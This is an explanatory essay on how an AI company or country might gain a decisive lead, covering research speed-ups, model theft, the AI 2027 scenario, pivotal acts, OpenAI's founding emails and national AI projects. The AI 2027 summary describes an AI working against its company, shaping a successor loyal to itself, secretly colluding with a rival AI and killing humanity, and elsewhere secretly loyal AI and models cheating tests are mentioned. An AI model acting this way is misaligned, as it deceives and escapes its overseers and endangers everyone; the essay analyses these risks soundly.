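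The company could get around the shortage by wasting fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

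The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of their cost. The uncertainty range for the compute figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the shortage because needing half as many chip-hours per result is much like having chips twice as fast.

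There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The models' final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, show no acceleration. The problems had quick feedback and answers that were easy to check, which much frontier research lacks. The models were also given the problems, so the test does not measure whether they can tell which problems are worth solving.

### Theft and copying

A follower can also close the gap without doing the research. If it steals the leader's newest trained parameters, it erases a thirty-month lead in a day. The two do not stay equal for long, because the thief has to run the stolen system on its own chips. If it has half as many chips as the leader, it has half the AI researchers and can run half the experiments, so on Tadepalli's formula it moves at half the speed. Against a leader running at ten times the old pace, it falls behind each month by what used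 to be five months of progress. Theft helps most when the thief has a lot of compute or can steal again. Stealing the methods takes longer to help, since the thief has to train its own model, but it would also speed up all the thief's later training.

Rivals can learn from released models, legally or in a legal gray area, by asking them many questions and training their own systems on the answers. This may be one reason followers stay within months of the frontier. But the method works only on models that outsiders can use, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best system private.

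A company that keeps its best model private and sells nothing else has less to spend on chips than one that sells its best model. Over several years that could easily lose it the lead, but over three months it would hardly matter. The company could also keep selling last year's model, which would bring in revenue and give competitors little help.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of a company getting ahead in this way, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. OpenBrain keeps its second major system, Agent-2, for internal research, but China steals the model early in 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at many times human speed, accelerate progress about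 fiftyfold. With more compute for experiments, they would accelerate it further.

Then OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Someone leaks the findings to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials now oversees the project. It must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the Chinese project is only about two months behind, and the story branches on that decision.

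In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the government comes to depend on it. The American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal while their governments believe they are negotiating a peace. In 2030 the resulting joint system kills humanity with biological weapons, some years after the people who thought they controlled the lead had lost it to their own AI.

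In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside experts. The government places rival companies' compute under OpenBrain, which allows time to build AI systems whose reasoning people can check and which stay under human control. Humanity survives and becomes very rich under a world government that carries the UN's name but is clearly run by the United States. The committee commands the AI systems that make this possible. So the good ending also has a small group gaining control over everyone else's AI development, and how good it is depends heavily on who sits on the committee.

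The authors offered this as one concrete possibility. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely year at the time, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Whether the speed-up has begun

The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the historical rate, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old rate, far less than thirty months.

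The forecasting group behind AI 2027 nevertheless found the estimate alarming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They now read METR's numbers as implying a speedup of that size. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

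They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027. Extending what staff report about their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a slower May.

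Most of these results rely on one company, so they are less independent than they appear. METR also acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had more than one plausible reading. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute as its AI improved, and that adjusting for this leaves AI responsible for less than half of the acceleration. That would reduce AI's contribution from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4 or 1.5 at most.

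A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that AI assistance had little to do with Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gotten the same one-off boost a year later.

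This fits the public scores well, but it doesn't fully explain newer data from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any training in reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A late start on reasoning cannot directly explain that, but more compute or one very good idea could. Something has sped up at both companies, but it is uncertain how much of the speedup comes from AI improving AI.

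### Could a company overpower nations?

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, thinks a rapid speed-up in AI progress could make one company stronger than its government. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she starts from the idea that only AI can defend against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find flaws before attackers' AI does. Auditors, police forces and armies may come to need it in the same way.

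That is tolerable while several companies sell systems of similar strength, because a customer who distrusts one system can use another to check it. If one company pulls far ahead, no other system is good enough to check that company's system. She writes that people would have to rely on Claude "to protect ourselves from Claude."

She sees two ways the company could then gain power. It could secretly train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the government, which would come to rely on it. Or it could keep its AI systems to itself and use them as a private workforce to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

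One objection is that the government would step in long before this. One of Cotra's readers thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the AI should value and who may use it. A company has no army, its data centres are large, immovable buildings on a power grid that others control, and its staff live under the state's laws. In June 2026 a single export directive made Anthropic withdraw two models from all its customers.

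The reply is convincing if officials know in time, but government does not speed up along with research. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours and Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, the 30 days of early access that American companies may voluntarily give the government would cover ten months of progress at the old rate. Officials might also hesitate to shut down the company whose AI was protecting their own networks. If the government does take over, the power will still be concentrated, but in the hands of whoever controls the executive.

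Cotra favors two rules, both checked by an outside body. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone secretly changing that. She has also considered keeping several companies level with each other, but a tighter race leaves each less time to make its AI safe.

The rule about sales directly targets the leader's research advantage, because rivals could use the leader's best system for their own research and learn from its answers. But it would also give everyone, including foreign governments, access to a dangerous new model as soon as its developer began using it. A company could not spend six months testing a model internally before release. The rule would probably need exceptions for testing, which a company seeking a secret lead would want to use.

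### What happens before a release

Most of what the public and regulators know about AI progress comes from released models. But a company can put a new system to work on developing its successor the day training ends, without releasing the system or having outsiders test it. If the successor is much better, the company can repeat the process. Outsiders might learn of a change in the balance of power only once it was a fait accompli.

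The leading companies already have unreleased models. In December 2026, Anthropic published performance data for three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). OpenAI has also disclosed an internal model from November. For now, outsiders see the frontier a few months late. If progress became ten times faster, three-month-old information would miss as much progress as thirty months brought at the old pace.

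Many legal powers also depend on a model's release. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that power is of little use if the model never enters the market. The American arrangement for early access likewise applies to models that companies plan to release to other users.

Outside evaluators can only partly show how far a company has automated its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after mid-July. Anthropic redacted from its wider assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other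 developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but a company would have the same reason to hide a decisive lead.

Anthropic has written that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI labs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their compute. Ord would add generation times. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company. All of these measures depend on companies choosing to report honestly, or on someone having the power to make them.

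### Whether counting chips would reveal a lead

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on counting chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which is a reason to doubt that counting chips would be enough. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

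California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with fewer could be among the best in the world and perhaps fall outside it. A training run of that size is also hard to spot. If each H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 29,000 of them could finish it in a hundred days, and the leading companies have many times that number. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips two companies owned could tell that both were able to train a frontier model, but not which of them had found a way to train a much better one.

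Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This fits Tadepalli's formula, since the experiments that produce better algorithms need compute. A chip count can therefore show who is in a position to race, but how a company uses its chips would be more revealing. If a company moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to internal research while its public products did not improve, that would be a fair sign that it had something better in-house.

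Limits based on training compute also become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, thirty months of progress cuts the compute needed to train a given model to about a sixteenth. A company working at ten times that pace would make the same progress in three months, and regulators would have to lower their threshold about sixteenfold every quarter to keep covering the same models.

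## The proposal that the first safe system should stop all others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a company with a commanding lead would have to stop the projects behind it quickly, or one of them would build an AI that kills everyone. He calls such a step a pivotal act.

The term "pivotal act" covers more than stopping rivals. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped write, researchers by late 2021 used it for any event that secures a decisive win for humanity or greatly improves its odds. For example, someone might copy human researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, which would give the copies centuries to work on alignment. But most of the debate has been about preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system.

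### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made his fullest case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

Yudkowsky starts from the difficulty of alignment. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but AI developers can do that only while their systems are too weak to kill everyone. The first time somebody runs a system strong enough to do so, its alignment has to hold under conditions in which nobody could have tested it. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He expects them to fail because they have no such book and only one try.

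He also expects many projects to reach this point. Chips are widely available and people keep publishing better algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first project able to act safely must do something large enough to stop the rest. Building something harmless is not enough, he says, because making a sponge is very safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, because he thought every real candidate was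 too far outside respectable opinion to discuss.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a weak, safe AI could stop every other project. If it could, people could probably do the same thing today without it. In his view, the system therefore has to be capable of killing everyone, and its makers have to build it so that it doesn't. They also can't practise, since people would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's chips. He would be satisfied with a system that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

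Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), grants that alignment has to work on the first critical try but thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments before then. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a similar point about recent models, arguing that developers don't need methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, only methods that carry over from each model to the next. One commenter replied that Anthropic's own reports show less confidence that newer models are aligned, because the tests depend partly on the models being unable to cheat them.

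The premise that one failure is enough also seems weaker than Yudkowsky presents it. Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to greatly advance human research, including research on defences, before any AI can overpower humanity. A leading developer with a safe system could then protect people from someone else's dangerous one with vaccines, better security or threats of retaliation. Whether that would work depends on how large an advantage attack has over defence, which nobody knows.

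### The arithmetic of stopping others

Suppose the leading project has five rivals, and each has a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster that kills everyone. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. The chance that all five avoid a disaster for a year is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. Over three years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

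The leader's own project is dangerous too. If it also carries a 5% yearly risk, the three-year totals depend on who keeps building:

| Who keeps building | Chance of disaster within three years |
|---|---|
| The leader and all five rivals | 60% |
| The five rivals only | 54% |
| The leader only | 14% |
| Nobody | 0% |

A leader that gives up its own work lowers the danger by only six or seven percentage points, while one that stops everyone else lowers it by about 46. This difference could persuade a leader to stop the others even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

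But each rival can make the same calculation. From any rival's position, the other five projects, including the leader, still carry a combined risk of 54%. If all six are well-meaning, each has a reason to stop the others. The project that acts may well be the one most confident in its own safety, and that confidence is a poor guide to which project is safest.

A leader that believes these numbers, and means to keep building afterwards, should also accept any pivotal act with less than a 54% chance of killing everyone. If each rival's yearly risk is 1% instead of 5%, that limit falls to 14%. So a leader that overestimates its rivals' recklessness could persuade itself to take a risk far worse than leaving them alone.

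It also matters whether the projects' failures are independent. Companies use similar alignment methods, so a flaw in those methods could appear in all of their systems at about the same time. In the extreme case, where either every project fails in a given year or none does, the rivals add nothing to the leader's 5% risk. Stopping them would then save nobody unless the leader stopped too. Yudkowsky's pessimism about all current methods supports the same conclusion, since on his view a leader using those methods is about as dangerous as its rivals. MIRI now campaigns for a global stop.

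### Why a halt might not be lifted

A leader could have other motives for stopping rival work. It may fear that a follower will overtake it through theft or a better idea. If it has already wrecked a competitor's data centre, it may want to keep the competitor and its government too weak to retaliate. Stopping rivals would also make it the only seller of the most useful product in the world, and its leaders would get the credit for saving everyone.

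Arbital lists preventing hostile superintelligences as a possible pivotal act and adds that "in the nice case" the prevention would be only temporary. On the figures above, if alignment is still unsolved when the three-year halt ends, the rivals' 23% yearly risk returns immediately. The group that imposed the halt would also decide whether alignment was solved, and it would lose money, status and protection by declaring it solved. The group would probably also fear retaliation more by then, because people would have had three years to resent the halt.

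Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the group should only end the immediate danger, then leave the larger decisions about the future to some wider process without locking in its own values. That is a sensible aim, and a group that had thought about it beforehand would be more likely to achieve it, but nobody outside the group could force it to follow through.

Independent safety research could easily fall under the halt too. Yudkowsky's argument requires software progress to stop, and safety researchers need capable models to study, chips for their experiments and freedom to publish. Their results can also make AI more useful, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves the product as well as its safety. The group could therefore sincerely believe that the halt required banning such work. It would also have a selfish reason to ban it, because outsiders might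 discover that its own system was unsafe. After a ban, only the group's employees could check whether the leader's 5% figure was correct. This would be an early case of the loss of outside correction that worries critics of long-lasting control.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, because he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated it. He denies that the first safe project should attack the others, though he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that one of the other projects will probably cause it if the world lets them continue.

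Much of his case is about the years before any attack. A laboratory that plans to shut down all others by force has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance towards the whole world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

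Word of the plan would also get out, since employees change jobs. Competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would race harder to build such a system first. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good, because they might also walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the chief executive.

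Critch also disputes the argument's assumption that the laboratory must do everything alone at the last minute. Well before AGI, a company will probably have systems with surprising abilities that it can show to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use against an AI that has escaped or a country that builds one recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning to build and use these tools themselves.

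In the follow-up he proposes a "pivotal process" instead. Several states and companies would each build part of an "AI immune system", including a more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters to shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky's reply was scathing. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. His criticism of the example is fair, because a network that can destroy any computer on Earth is a power to halt, whoever assembled it, and somebody has to decide when it fires. But the criticism doesn't address the point about racing, because a network that many states build in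 the open gives each of them less reason to fear a sudden attack by one laboratory.

Other readers thought Critch had misread his opponents. One wrote that people who favour a pivotal act aren't overlooking regulators, but doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations to care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that extra participants would slow the most careful project when it had least time. The overall risk of disaster can rise even as a project becomes less likely to cause one itself. He also wanted people to look for milder pivotal acts. In his example, from the discussion under Critch's post, fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally, without mass destruction of property.

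Christiano mostly agrees with Critch. He points out that an AI laboratory with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Changing policy by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano puts its chances well above the odds of survival that Yudkowsky gives.

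Events since 2022 partly support Critch. The US directive against Anthropic and the EU's new enforcement powers show that governments have become interested in dangerous models without any laboratory attacking another. But no authority can stop training worldwide, and under Yudkowsky's argument, only a worldwide halt would count.

### Bostrom's case for preventive powers

Bostrom gave a more general argument for strong preventive powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that beforehand. He argues that cities would not have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and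 a battery.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. The reasoning behind the last point is much like the calculation about five rivals. If a million people could each destroy a city, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wanting to, the chance of at least one attempt each year would be about 63%.

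Bostrom considers slowing the development of dangerous technology and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but doubts that either could be a complete solution. He puts more weight on extremely effective preventive policing and on global governance strong enough to settle disputes between great powers. He illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious activity.

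He doesn't recommend building this now. He acknowledges that such surveillance could sustain a despotic government, and that even preparing a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky if nobody intends to use it. He argues that a vulnerable world gives people a reason to want these powers, which they must weigh against the reasons to fear them.

Bostrom's argument gives little support to a company acting alone, compared with Yudkowsky's plan. He wants governing institutions to hold the power to prevent disasters, and a secret attack by one laboratory is an example of the anarchy he wants to end. His argument does suggest that the halt could not be short, because if the urn holds several black balls, policing would still be needed after people solve AI alignment.

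### The founders of OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning about who would control AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In 2016, Musk wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

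By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company. In a July memo, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, set the aim of an "overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. Musk wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, leaving him about a quarter of the influence.

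On 20 September Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* wrongly credits that phrase, the letter's best known, to Musk. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

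Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. They expected him to keep control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that he wanted to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had also argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual in it. If they were right, a laboratory's staff may not be able to restrain its leader by threatening to leave.

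They questioned the others' motives and their own. They could not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted neglecting the issue of control because they were thinking about the money they might make from their shares in two or three years. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

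OpenAI (2024) published the letter during a lawsuit with Musk, so the selection of emails favors OpenAI. The letter is still good evidence about motives because it is unflattering to everyone involved. All four men talked about safety, and within one negotiation their concern about safety had become mixed with concerns about ownership and titles and fear of a competitor.

### A promise to stop competing

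In January 2018 Brockman wrote to his co-founders that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a race. That year OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

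This is close to the reverse of a pivotal act, because the follower stops itself. On the figures above, if all five followers kept such a promise, the three-year risk would fall from 60% to 14% without any attack.

The promise probably no longer guides OpenAI. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*, and the promise is not among them. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, a much looser commitment. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's public policy agenda also names the five principles, rather than the Charter, as the guide to the company's work. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website on 24 June, with the promise intact. OpenAI had stopped mentioning the promise without withdrawing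 it, although Altman's principles include being transparent about when, how and why they change.

The promise would matter now if OpenAI took it literally. Anthropic has the best public model, and the *AI 2027* forecasters' odds of AI beating top experts before 2028 are near the Charter's trigger. OpenAI is still competing, and the wording allows this because OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and can always maintain that it will get there first.

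Altman now argues against any single winner. According to Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. A company that stepped aside and helped the leader would be helping to give one group that power. OpenAI also promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but that promise binds only OpenAI, and the project it assisted might not have made a similar one.

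## A national project to reach superintelligence first

Altman wants nobody to have sole control of advanced AI. Others think somebody will gain that control anyway, and that this should be a democratic government. They propose that the United States, probably with allies, reach superintelligence before China and then use its lead to set terms for everyone else.

### The case for a democratic lead

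Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would decide wars. He compares its advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

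He worries most about a dictatorship reaching superintelligence first. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or rebel, but robots programmed to obey would do neither, so a ruling party could stay in power permanently. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can experiment and correct its errors. He sees the race as a way to protect that ability, and his argument doesn't depend on Americans having better values.

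Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. A careful developer might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check whether it can trust its newest systems. It could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if its lead were only two months.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the work. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the Commission for citing no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage, according to Mateusz, a writer at the think tank Convergence Analysis.

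Dario Amodei's version relies more on allies. In October 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* restated the plan in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other against hostile AI and would have to adopt safeguards against repression at home, such as a court that could switch off autonomous weapons. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Amodei runs the company with the best public model, so he also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors.

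### How a lead would turn into terms

A national project would first bring the country's AI companies together. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into something like a defence contractor, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a forecast, because he thinks that officials who understand superintelligence will not leave it to a start-up, any more than they would have left the atomic bomb to one. Amodei would instead keep the companies separate and put them under a regulator modelled on the one for aviation, with the power to block dangerous models.

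The government then denies chips to its rivals while its own developers pull ahead, and uses the better AI to build better weapons and defences. Finally, it offers terms to other countries, which Aschenbrenner divides into two groups. Close allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did under the Quebec Agreement. Everyone else would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not attack them with superintelligence. This arrangement would create the power to halt advanced AI development worldwide, partly by consent and partly by American force.

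The Quebec Agreement is an unfortunate model, since the United States shut Britain out of atomic research within three years of signing it.

The timing of the offer to China is a bigger problem. Aschenbrenner would make it once the United States was clearly going to win, so that Beijing had no better option. But China would then be giving up its only means of protection in exchange for a promise of good behaviour that it could not enforce. Baruch's plan had a similar flaw, because the Soviets would have had to reveal their secrets before the Americans gave up anything. Chinese leaders who saw the offer coming might also prefer to attack while they still could. Aschenbrenner knows about this danger and hopes the offer itself would prevent it.

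Amodei's coalition avoids some of this because it has no point at which outsiders must surrender. It would also give its members less power. If China refused to join, the members could withhold chips, compete and defend themselves, but he describes no way to make China stop.

### Export controls as a partial power to halt

The United States already has the chip controls that the plan calls for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a federal agency, decides which AI chips and chipmaking machines require an export licence. Refusing licences makes compute scarcer and more expensive in China, so developers there can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, but it doesn't forbid them to train models.

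How much the controls slow Chinese companies depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese company with a quarter of its American competitor's chips. By the formula Tadepalli uses, if both companies employ equally good human researchers, the Chinese company makes progress about 54% as fast. If AI systems do the research at both companies, the Chinese company also has a quarter of the researchers, and it progresses only 25% as fast. The same controls could therefore slow Chinese companies much more once research is automated.

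These restrictions are only partly effective, though. China makes its own chips, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which he thought China could afford. Chinese companies can also copy American models. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones.

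The US government has also loosened the controls repeatedly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite its decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also finds the controls looser than Aschenbrenner expected. In June 2026, Amodei was asking Congress to tighten them by passing two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

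The effect of the controls is hard to measure. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American one, but that gap also reflects talent, money and copying, and nobody can observe what it would be without controls. The gap does show that controls of this strength have not kept China away from the frontier. If the House committee is right about copying, the three-month gap may understate the effect of scarce chips, and it would widen if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

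### Could a lead overcome nuclear weapons?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons, so an American lead would give complete dominance only if superintelligence could make China's arsenal useless. Aschenbrenner thinks it could. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

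The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

A simple calculation supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two get through. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker needs a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. The country only has to reduce that chance slightly to make it likely that at least one weapon gets through.

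Failures to stop individual weapons might not be independent. A cyberattack on the command system could disable the whole arsenal at once, and then 99% reliability would mean a 99% chance of success. But a single hidden flaw in the attacker's method could let dozens of weapons through. The attacker could never rehearse the full attack, so its government would have to trust its AI's prediction that no city would be lost.

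Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully analyse superintelligence, because by definition people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real risk today. The reply is fair, but accepting that superintelligence is hard to imagine makes confident predictions of dominance harder to defend.

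How much control a country would gain by reaching superintelligence first depends largely on the size of its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that no single step in capability may be decisive. On a hypothetical scale of capability, a country with level 30 AI might overwhelm one with level 15 AI but gain little advantage over one with level 29 AI. A rival a few months behind would have very good AI to work on countermeasures, unless an intelligence explosion had widened the gap to many levels in that time.

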